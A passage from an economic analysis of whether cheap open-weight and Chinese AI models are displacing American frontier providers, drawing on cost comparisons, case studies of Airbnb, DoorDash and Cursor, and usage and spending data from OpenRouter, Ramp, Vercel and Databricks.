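Kimi's $5.60 covers only running the model. A law firm would still need someone to read all 100 drafts to find the 15 that are complete and correct the other 85. The fine-tuned Kimi missed 12.4 per cent of the criteria on average, compared with 8.9 per cent for Opus, or about two more misses per task. Kimi saves $8.70 per task, so the saving disappears if each extra miss costs more than about $4 to find and fix, which is less than a minute of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

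Lindy's users correct the assistant's bad drafts themselves, so poor work costs Lindy money only if they complain or leave. Its model bill was also large compared with its payroll. A law firm spends far more on the people who check the work than on the model, so accuracy matters more to it than a lower model price.

Fine-tuning also costs money. Harvey later worked with Fireworks AI on Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 trained for legal work, and used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. That is roughly 216,000 chip-hours, or about $1.1 million at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour. If each task saved $8.70, as in the earlier test, Harvey would need about 124,000 tasks to recover that cost. It also paid for training data from human experts and needed engineers to run the project.

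Tenet improved more than the fine-tuned K2.6. Its all-pass rate rose by nine points, to almost double that of the original K3, and it also did better on two legal tests from other companies that it had not been trained on. Harvey saved even more on a narrower job, extracting facts from as many as 10,000 documents at once. A fine-tuned GLM-5.2 gave better answers and citations than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. But Harvey released Tenet as a research preview, and these results do not show that Harvey has stopped buying Claude for its customers.

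### Cheap closed models

Lindy and Fireworks AI both compared cheap open models with more expensive closed ones, but a buyer can also choose a cheap closed model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per task, compared with $0.32 for GLM-5.2. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 and scored three points higher than either. Scott's *The open-weight discount just evaporated. Recheck your build-vs-buy math* gives $0.37 for GLM, but that figure is second-hand, while the $0.32 comes directly from Artificial Analysis.

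The closed models were cheaper per task even though their output tokens cost more. Scott reports that Grok used about 14,000 tokens per task and GLM about 43,000. Grok's output would cost about $0.08 per task at $6 per million tokens, and GLM's would cost about $0.19 at $4.40 per million. Luna's output also cost $6 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

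Open models regained the lead within weeks. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent on 31 July, but Artificial Analysis found that a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash still cost about 60 per cent less per task and scored only one point lower. A chart that Willison reproduced puts DeepSeek's cost at roughly $0.028 per task. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for the same amount of output that cost $25 from Opus 4.8.

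Much of DeepSeek's advantage came from a discount on repeated text. An AI agent sends the same instructions and documents to the model at each step, and a provider can store its processed copy instead of processing them again. DeepSeek took about 98 per cent off the price of this stored text, while most providers took off 90 per cent, so at the same input price a DeepSeek customer would pay about a fifth as much for it. But the 98 per cent discount applied to DeepSeek's own API. A company that uses an American host to keep its data out of China, as Lindy does, cannot assume it will get the same discount.

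OpenAI's price cut fits what Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, had told NPR two weeks earlier. He expected American providers to respond to Chinese models, and so doubted that those models would keep gaining. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) likewise describes the two companies as releasing cheaper models to keep cost-conscious customers. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models offered most of the best combinations of score and cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

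The choice of closed model greatly affects the cost of legal work. In November, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Sol a pass rate of 12.1 per cent at $2.25 per task and Kimi K3 12.9 per cent at $4.14. A fully passed task therefore cost about $19 with Sol and $32 with Kimi. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $238, so a firm that compared Kimi only with Claude would have overlooked an American model cheaper than both. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was cheaper still, at about $4 per passed task.

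OpenAI's models did even better once the test penalised invented facts. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a draft gets no credit if it contains an invented fact that would mislead a reader on an important point. GPT-6.2 Sol passed 11.1 per cent of tasks at a cost of $1.92 per task, and no model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai was among the top fifteen entries.

### Routing between models

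A company can also use several models and choose one for each request, which is called routing. In the simplest version, software sorts requests by type, so it might send a meeting summary to DeepSeek and a difficult contract to Claude. The sorting can also take the subject into account. Grupen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did best in regulatory work, Opus 4.7 in corporate transactions, and Sonnet 4.6 in tax and privacy. They expect the strongest legal products to use several models from the start.

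In the adviser set-up of the Fireworks AI test, GLM 5.1 did the research and drafting and determined when to call Opus 4.7 for help, usually while checking a draft. It made 0.83 calls per task on average. The pair passed 18 tasks, more than Opus alone, but this difference could also be due to chance. This set-up relies on GLM to detect when it needs help, so a confident mistake may never reach Opus. Fireworks AI later published code for a version in which Claude reviews the cheaper model's work before it finishes.

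The costs of that run show that routing can cut a frontier provider's revenue by roughly three-quarters, even when the provider keeps the customer. GLM alone cost $121, and GLM with Opus cost $368. The $247 difference covers the calls to Opus and the extra work GLM did after receiving advice. Anthropic would therefore have earned at most that amount, compared with $954 if Opus had done the same tasks alone.

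Several accounts suggest that companies already work this way. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says a company could plausibly use an open model for one task and Claude for another, but cautions against describing the trend as a wholesale migration. Tunguz quotes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which has in some cases kept its AI costs roughly flat by routing requests to cheaper models while its token use grew rapidly. Flat total costs do not show how much of the money still goes to frontier providers.

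Routing can also keep all of a customer's spending with one American company. A customer can send routine requests to OpenAI's Luna and hard ones to its Sol. This gives OpenAI a reason to sell a cheap model even if some customers use it to replace a more expensive one.

A provider that keeps even a small part of a customer's work has a better chance of winning back the rest, because the customer can easily try its new model or respond to a price cut. But a router makes it just as easy to leave. In July 2026 a company could have moved its routine requests from GLM-5.2 to Luna, and three weeks later to DeepSeek, with new tests each time but without rebuilding its product.

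## Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor: Chinese models inside American products

Routing works best when a company can swap one model for another without changing the rest of its product. Some American companies have built Chinese models more deeply into their products. Airbnb uses them in customer service. DoorDash uses one to review its engineers' code, among other jobs. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model from a Chinese one and sold it under its own name.

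More is public about these three companies than about most because Congress investigated them. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China opened a joint inquiry in April 2026, mainly over security, and published their findings on 20 November. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees chose them as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how common it is for American products to use Chinese models.

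A Chinese model reduces OpenAI's or Anthropic's income only if it does work that they were doing or would otherwise have won. Some jobs are worth doing only at a very low price, and a company would drop them rather than pay frontier prices. Other jobs move directly from human staff or older software to an open model, so the American providers miss a possible sale without losing existing business.

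### Airbnb's customer service

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a US-based service provider's infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes two uses: an AI assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Airbnb's assistant has also used closed American models. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said it had built the assistant on 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google (Fortune, 2025). He called Qwen "fast and cheap" and said Airbnb did not use OpenAI's latest models much in production. By May 2026 he was describing the mix as mainly open models, some of them American, in an interview carried by ArcaMax. Models other than Qwen may therefore write some of the 80,000 replies,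 and the total does not show how many come from OpenAI's or Google's models.

Speed matters as well as price. Airbnb said the assistant had cut the average time to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds and reduced the share of users who needed a human representative by 15 per cent.

The summaries are a good example of work for which a company wants a model it can adapt. A general model needs instructions with every request, such as what Airbnb's case categories mean, which details the next support agent will need and how to lay them out. Fine-tuning on past cases teaches the model these things once, so requests can be shorter and a smaller, faster model may do the job well enough.

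In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI says that better instructions improve a product only up to a point, after which training the model can improve quality, speed and cost together. Fireworks AI sells this kind of training, but Airbnb's engineers reported a similar result. Under the headline "Frontier quality at 1% of the cost", Airbnb's *Tech Blog* describes testing a fine-tuned model called E2B against frontier APIs on a real classification task. Google uses the label E2B for some of its small open-weight models, so this one may well be American. In that case the saving came from open weights and a narrow task, not from the model being Chinese.

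A rough calculation gives the size of the sale that a frontier provider might have made. Suppose each support case runs to 3,000 tokens and each summary to 200. At the price of Claude Opus 4.8, 250,000 summaries would cost

250,000 × (3,000 × $5 + 200 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $5,000 a day

or about $1.8 million a year. Grok 4.5, a cheaper closed model, would cost $1,800 a day. A company of Airbnb's size could afford either, so it is not obvious that frontier prices ruled the job out. The question for Airbnb is whether a summary is worth two cents, and the public record does not answer it.

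It is also unclear whether Airbnb took work away from an American provider. Its assistant already used OpenAI and Google models in 2025, and Qwen has probably answered some requests that those models could have handled, but there is no public evidence that they used to handle them. The clearest change is that 15 per cent fewer users needed a human agent, and no AI company was doing that work before.

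### DoorDash's code reviewer

DoorDash told the investigators that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each family. The total was therefore at least $125,000, which is very little for a company like DoorDash, but it could be far higher because $5,000 is only a minimum.

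DoorDash has described in detail how it uses AI models to review changes to its software. A "scout" model reads each proposed change and flags suspicious places, then a "reviewer" model investigates each flag and drops the false alarms. In July 2026 DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang announced that the company was sending the harder work to an American frontier model and the lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) recounts this in its letter to the company and adds that the new arrangement replaced one built on two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

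DoorDash compared the arrangements on DashBench, its own test that replays 105 past code changes. Recall is the share of known problems the system found, and precision is the share of problems it reported that were real. Both give more weight to serious problems.

| Scout and reviewer | Recall | Precision | Cost per code change | Cost per real problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 (the earlier system) | 53.6% | 87.0% | $3.91 | $0.82 |
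| Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.8 | 45.8% | 82.3% | $2.35 | $0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 65.2% | 89.2% | $3.81 | $0.75 |
| Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 18.0% | 92.2% | $3.53 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 30.7% | 84.1% | $0.75 | $0.48 |

Replacing Sonnet with Kimi and keeping Opus saved $1.56 per change but made the reviews worse. Then replacing Opus with Fable added $1.46 and made the reviews better than they had been with Sonnet and Opus. DoorDash therefore saved money on one Anthropic model and spent nearly all of it on a more expensive one. DashBench did not include Sonnet with Fable, so Kimi's contribution to the improvement is unknown. Kimi did worse than Sonnet when each was paired with Opus, which suggests that most of the improvement came from Fable and that Kimi mainly lowered the price.

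This is the clearest case at either Airbnb or DoorDash of a Chinese model taking work from an American provider. Anthropic lost the scouting work but little income. If Kimi accounts for $0.30 of the new $3.81, Anthropic's income per code change fell from $3.91 to $3.51, or about 10 per cent. In the Fireworks AI test on legal work, where the cheap model did most of the job and called Opus only for advice, the fall was roughly three-quarters. A frontier provider's loss from routing depends heavily on which part of the work the customer keeps for it.

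DoorDash's own saving was also small. Its reviewer covers more than 10,000 code changes a week, according to daily.dev. Saving ten cents on each comes to about $52,000 a year, if the average change costs as much to review as those in DashBench. Better reviews were probably worth more to DoorDash. The new pair found 80 per cent of the critical problems and the old pair 62.5 per cent, although the test included only 40 such problems, and DoorDash warns that results vary from run to run.

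Much less is known about the other Chinese models at DoorDash. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory as uses across the three companies. A model that costs a few thousand dollars to run may be doing a small job that nobody would have paid Anthropic to do, or it may have replaced use of Claude that cost ten times as much. The committees asked DoorDash for monthly requests, tokens and costs for each Chinese model and each business function. Comparing those figures with DoorDash's earlier bills from American providers could show whether the Chinese models replaced American ones.

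### What makes a model slow to replace

DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model that it had embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. It gave these estimates to committees that feared American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models, so it had an incentive to make switching look easy. That makes the six-month estimate more believable than the claim about its other uses.

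An engineer can change the model quickly by loading different weights or sending requests to a different address. Adapting the systems built around the old model's behaviour takes longer. DoorDash has not publicly explained its six-month delay, but other programs may rely on the exact format of the old model's answers, or use cut-off points that engineers chose to suit its usual mistakes. If the company fine-tuned the old model, it has to fine-tune the new one too, because fine-tuned weights work only with the model they came from. Approval and testing also take time.

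The DashBench results show why testing is slow. With Opus as the reviewer, replacing Sonnet with Kimi raised the share of critical problems found from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent, but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.3 per cent for problems one level down and from 51.4 to 26.8 per cent for minor ones. Someone at DoorDash had to decide whether that was acceptable. The test also took a lot of preparation. DoorDash started with about 1,000 past code changes, asked the engineers who wrote them to label the problems, and checked by hand wherever the labels disagreed with an AI judge. Now that this work is done, DoorDash can test the next model much faster.

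DoorDash also designed its reviewer so that engineers can change the scout and the reviewer separately. A company that plans for replacement this way can switch quickly, while others will be slow to leave any model, Chinese or American. With an open-weight model, DoorDash can at least keep running its own copy during those six months.

Price cuts do less for American providers when customers need a long time to switch models. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July, customers with simple uses could have moved to it within days. Replacing DoorDash's embedded model could take up to half a year, so the company would have to expect the new price to stay attractive long enough to recover the cost of the project. By then another cheap open model may be available.

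### How Cursor became a competitor of its suppliers

Anysphere had more to gain from a cheaper model than Airbnb or DoorDash did, because it sells AI. Its product is Cursor, a programming tool that uses AI models to read, write and correct code. For years Cursor relied mainly on models from other companies, particularly Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell their own programming tools, Claude Code and Codex.

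Anysphere had to buy tokens at its suppliers' prices while competing with tools whose makers paid only the cost of running their own models. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates from outside the company that Cursor was taking in about $4 billion a year at a gross margin of roughly minus 20 per cent, so it spent about $1.20 on delivering the service for every dollar of sales. The spending figure covers all delivery costs, including computing for Cursor's own models.

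Cursor responded by training a model for its own product. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, compares a model to a storage drive with limited space. A general model has to use some of that space for poetry and medicine, but Cursor needs only software engineering inside Cursor. A model that specialises in this can be smaller, and Cassano said it costs about a tenth as much as Opus. The later Composer 2.5 has list prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, exactly a tenth of Opus 4.8's prices.

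Cursor could have trained a model from scratch, but Cassano told Sequoia Capital that this would have taken very long. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names three open Chinese models that the team considered as a starting point: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek did better than Kimi on two of the team's three tests, but Kimi had the most programming knowledge and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

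The training had two main stages. The team first continued Kimi's original training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used fairly short passages for most of this stage, then passages of up to about 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large projects, and finally a short set of worked coding tasks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task several times in a copy of Cursor with the same tools that customers use, and the training made its more successful approaches more likely. The team also rewarded clear communication and penalised wasted effort, more harshly on easy tasks than on hard ones.

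The results below come from tests run in Cursor's software, except the Terminal-Bench score for Opus, which comes from Claude Code. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. The other two tests are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
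| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor's training added 25 points on CursorBench and much less on the public tests. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and measured against that score, the training would have brought almost no improvement. Cursor wrote CursorBench, and the benchmark resembles the training, so scoring above Opus on it is weak evidence that Composer is the better programmer in general. That hardly matters for Anysphere, since its customers use the model inside Cursor. CursorBench tasks also look more like real requests. The typical correct solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in the public SWE-bench tests, and the instructions are much shorter.

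Sonya Huang, who interviewed Cassano for Sequoia Capital, raised the main objection to this strategy, which is that larger general models had overtaken earlier small coding models by improving at everything. Cassano replied that the large laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models are partly specialised too, and that Cursor was applying the same lesson by scaling up its data. The results in the table partly support him, since Composer 2 came close to the best closed models at a much lower cost, but GPT-5.4 still scored higher. Because Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months, Cursor has to keep retraining to stay close.

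Open weights let a company keep training a model on its own users' reactions, which a customer can hardly do through an API. Cursor's web page *Composer* describes using these reactions as a training signal and releasing improved versions several times a day. Few companies could copy the whole approach. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train models, and considered that a small number. Many more buyers could do the kind of fine-tuning that Airbnb did.

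When Anysphere launched Cursor's Composer 2 model in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. VentureBeat reported that a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own machine and reading the model's name in an outgoing request. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor, which confirmed the origin. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot. The share of computing is a poor measure of Kimi's contribution, because the base model already achieved more than half of Composer 2's score on CursorBench, and Cursor would have needed much longer without it.

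Of the three companies, Anysphere probably took the most work from American frontier providers. When a programmer in Cursor chooses Composer for a task that Claude would otherwise have done, Anthropic loses a sale. But some of Composer 2's requests came from Cursor's earlier model, Composer 1.5, rather than from Anthropic or OpenAI. Cursor's autocomplete runs on a separate small model. Programmers may also give Composer 2 long or speculative jobs that they would never have paid Opus to do, since it costs a tenth as much. Measuring how much of Composer 2's work came from each source would require Cursor's records of which models its users chose before and after the launch.

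SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, obtained the right to buy Anysphere in April and announced in June that it would do so for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX aimed to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming. The April deal also gave Cursor access to SpaceX's large computing clusters. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). By early December, SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build".

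Cursor may stop using Kimi. Cassano had hoped that later versions of Composer would use Cursor's own base model. Composer 2.5 used Kimi K2.5 again, and Grok Build still offers it, but SpaceX and Cursor have also been training a model together. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported that Cursor pointed to Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build. If Grok replaces Composer, Anthropic and OpenAI will have lost the work to an American competitor that a Chinese model helped to establish.

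### Why sales figures miss this use

Airbnb and DoorDash both told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Their spending went on computing. When Airbnb's model summarises a support call, Airbnb pays the US service provider for the use of its machines, and Alibaba earns nothing. Airbnb's payment records would therefore show an ordinary bill from an American supplier, with no sign of Chinese AI. DoorDash likewise had no purchases from Chinese developers to count, so it had to define its $5,000 threshold by computing and serving costs.

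Moonshot may have received some money for Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". A company that bought Cursor for its engineers, however, paid only Anysphere, so any spending record would list it as the customer of an American software firm. Until Fynn's discovery, that company could not have known that Composer 2 came from a Chinese model. Product names also obscure the models' origin in DashBench, where DoorDash tested Kimi K2.6 and Composer 2.5 as separate scouts, although both descend from Moonshot's models.

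Low Chinese sales are therefore poor evidence that American providers are safe. In the Airbnb summaries example, Anthropic could have missed out on $1.8 million a year while Chinese companies earned nothing. Free use can also make the threat look larger than it is. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public collection of open models over the preceding year, a figure Bot Mutiny takes from the House report. But each download counts once, whether an engineer tries the model for an afternoon or a company uses it to summarise 250,000 cases a day.

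The American providers' accounts would not show much either. Anthropic can see that DoorDash has stopped buying Sonnet for its code reviews, and it can see the new spending on Fable, but it has no record of a job that Airbnb gave to Qwen from the start.

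## OpenRouter and Ramp: how much American business has moved

OpenRouter and Ramp supply some of the data missing from the providers' own accounts. OpenRouter sells developers access to hundreds of models through a single account and counts the tokens each model handles. The leading American closed models have lost most of their share of use on OpenRouter since early 2025. Ramp (2026) tracks card and bill payments by more than 85,000 American businesses, including payments to AI companies. The proportions of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI and Anthropic both rose between June and October 2026.

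### Tokens on OpenRouter

The closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled 64 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 23 per cent in July 2026, according to Taboga's study of share prices. Their volume rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.19 trillion tokens a week. Dividing volume by share gives a total for the marketplace of about 0.5 trillion tokens a week at the start and 57 trillion at the end. Use of the four laboratories' closed models therefore grew 39-fold, while use of all other models grew about 230-fold. These figures are consistent with customers moving no existing work and giving most of their new work to other models.

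Open-weight models account for most of that growth. *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report on open-source AI, lists open-weight models in the top seven places on OpenRouter. In late 2025 they made up about a third of the platform's tokens.

OpenRouter has customers all over the world, so its totals are a poor guide to American demand. Among its American users, Chinese models account for 30 to 46 per cent of tokens, according to published figures. These users chose a service designed to make changing models easy, and many are developers or small software companies. The share is also measured in tokens, so one popular application can outweigh a thousand ordinary businesses.

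The marketplace is small next to the providers' direct sales. At $1.86 per million tokens, the average price of closed models there in 2025, the four laboratories' weekly volume would cost

13.19 million × $1.86 ≈ $24.5 million

OpenRouter is good evidence of what developers choose when they can switch easily, but even a large loss of share there would barely affect US frontier providers' income. Anthropic alone took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026.

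### Payments at Ramp

Ramp cannot tell from a payment which model a company used, so it counts payments to model-serving platforms. These platforms offer many models, including open and Chinese ones, through one account. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 4.5 per cent of businesses paying for AI used such a platform in January 2026 and 5.8 per cent in June. Later Ramp reports put the share at 6.1 per cent in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4 per cent in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). Among all businesses in the sample, including those that buy no AI, the August figure was 3.6 per cent. In November, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), gave no newer figure in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

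Hardly any of these businesses had left the American providers. In June, 93.2 per cent of platform users also paid Anthropic, 85.8 per cent paid OpenAI and 96.4 per cent paid at least one of them. The remaining 3.6 per cent are about two in every thousand businesses that pay for AI, and some of those may use a platform to reach Claude or GPT.

Platform users also spend heavily on AI. Their median spending in June was $248 per employee, up 21 per cent from May, compared with $10.59 for all businesses paying for AI. Ramp takes this as a sign that cheaper models let companies do more with AI, since their total spending has not fallen. Another explanation is that only companies with large AI bills have enough to gain from testing an alternative. Comparing different companies cannot show what platform users would have spent without open models.

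Ramp expects the number of open-model users to be lower than the count of platform users, because the platforms also sell closed models. But the count leaves out companies that run an open model on rented machines, as Airbnb does, as well as the use of free tools and of personal accounts for work.

The sample is not typical of American business either. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, notes that Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies and that the sample omits large enterprises using other spending tools. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now publishes Ramp's adoption figures in its public database. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers.

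A more serious problem is that adoption is a yes-or-no measure. A company that sends nine-tenths of its work to DeepSeek and keeps Claude for the rest still counts as an Anthropic customer. Lindy, which still offers Claude Sonnet, would probably fall within the 96.4 per cent.

The measure also gives every business the same weight, although, according to Kharazian, 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. In September the median business in that group spent $9,568 per employee on AI, about 600 times the overall median of $15.70. Even if the whole group used model-serving platforms, it would make up only about a sixth of platform users, and the median for platform users could still be $248. These businesses could therefore move a great deal of spending to open models without much effect on the adoption figures.

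Anthropic depends on even fewer customers than that figure suggests. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites the company's prospectus in reporting that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. If one of them left, Ramp's adoption rate would count at most one fewer business.

### Why the records disagree

Some disagreement would remain even if the two samples were identical, because OpenRouter counts tokens and Ramp follows payments. At OpenRouter's average prices for 2025, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, the four laboratories' 23 per cent of tokens would bring them

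(0.23 × $1.86) / (0.23 × $1.86 + 0.77 × $0.23) ≈ 71 per cent

of the spending. In January 2025, with 64 per cent of tokens, they would have had about 93 per cent. Their share of spending would then have fallen by 23 percentage points, a little over half the fall in their share of tokens.

These prices are from 2025, and the illustration assumes that every other model is open and charges the average open price. Newer prices change the result considerably. If the closed price is $0.56, Ramp's October 2026 figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the open price is unchanged, the laboratories would have only 42 per cent of the spending. That share is probably too low, because open prices have also fallen.

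Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for web applications, publishes shares of both tokens and spending. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 per cent of tokens in June 2026 but received less than 4 per cent of spending. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* puts the July shares at 36 per cent of tokens and nearly 9 per cent of spending. Tokens from closed models therefore cost about ten times as much as those from open-weight models in June and a little under six times as much in July. On OpenRouter, the four laboratories would receive 75 per cent of spending at the June ratio and 63 per cent at the July ratio, compared with 71 per cent at the 2025 prices.

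Spending on closed models through Vercel's gateway was still growing quickly in June. Total spending rose 27 per cent that month and closed models made up at least 96 per cent of the total, so spending on them must have risen by at least 22 per cent. July was worse for the American companies, since the open-weight share of spending more than doubled. Google lost the most. According to Vercel, its share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than halved in a month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. DeepSeek also picked up most of what Google lost across the gateway. Unlike the OpenRouter totals, this looks like one supplier replacing another in the same kind of work.

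Open-weight models reached 62 per cent of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, a single-day record, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But in June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, about twice the proportion at Ramp.

Databricks, which supplies data and AI systems to businesses, has a sample that better represents established companies. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports Databricks' figures for more than 10,000 organisations that use the company's gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in early November. This share covers only models that Databricks hosts, so it excludes what those organisations buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Over the same months, the proportion of organisations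 that had used only one provider fell from 64 to 28 per cent. This second figure deserves little weight because it counts every provider an organisation has tried since 20 July, even once, so the proportion could only fall.

| Record | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens handled by closed models of four American laboratories | 23% in July 2026 |
| Vercel | Tokens handled by open-weight models | 36% in July 2026 |
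| Vercel | Spending on open-weight models | Nearly 9% in July 2026 |
| Databricks | Tokens handled by open-weight models, among those it hosts | 30.9% in early November 2026 |
| Ramp | AI-buying businesses that pay a model-serving platform | 6.4% in August 2026 |
| Ramp | All businesses that pay DeepSeek directly | 0.3% in September 2026 |

Together, the records fit a market in which a minority of businesses use open models, those businesses process a great many tokens with them, and the tokens bring in little money. The Databricks figures strongly suggest that start-ups are not the only businesses using open models. None of the records measures how much existing OpenAI and Anthropic customers have cut their spending in order to use an open model, which is the amount that matters most to the two companies.

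### How strongly customers respond to price

Economists use elasticity to measure how buyers respond to price. It is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Estimates for AI models differ greatly, mainly because they compare different things.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025), a study of OpenRouter traffic by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. At that rate, a model at a tenth of the price would have roughly 15 per cent more use. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, which attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off. Use can therefore look almost unrelated to price even when every buyer cares about price. The estimate is therefore not a guide to what would happen if Anthropic halved the price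 of Claude, or if someone released an equally good model at half the price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one from OpenRouter and Microsoft data. A 10 per cent price cut would then increase use by slightly more than 10 per cent and leave the provider's revenue almost unchanged. Processing the extra tokens would add costs, so profit would probably fall. On this estimate, a provider has little reason to cut prices unless a competitor forces it to.

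The prices of $1.86 and $0.23 come from a third study, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one cost less and did at least as well in tests. Moving that work to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. Extrapolating from OpenRouter to the whole market, they estimated unrealised savings of about $25 billion a year.

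Customers in 2025 may not have cared about price, or they may equally have wanted things that tests do not measure, such as reliability, support and the other complementary assets that Taboga describes. The $25 billion estimate excludes the value lost to a weaker service and the cost of switching. It also depends on the doubtful assumption that companies buying directly from OpenAI or through a large cloud contract could have saved as much as OpenRouter's customers.

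By 2026 customers were resisting the highest prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

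According to Ramp, that model, Claude Fable 5, accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much and accounted for 25 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23 per cent of their spending there. Ramp concludes that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. Anthropic also had to keep Fable users' data for 30 days, which some of them resented, so price was probably not the only obstacle.

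Customers who rejected Fable did not necessarily choose an open model. Some companies set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. According to Ramp, the growth in volume came mainly from standard American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. But the top models (Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's Astra) took 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up from 67.7 per cent a month earlier.

### How an open model can lower prices without winning customers

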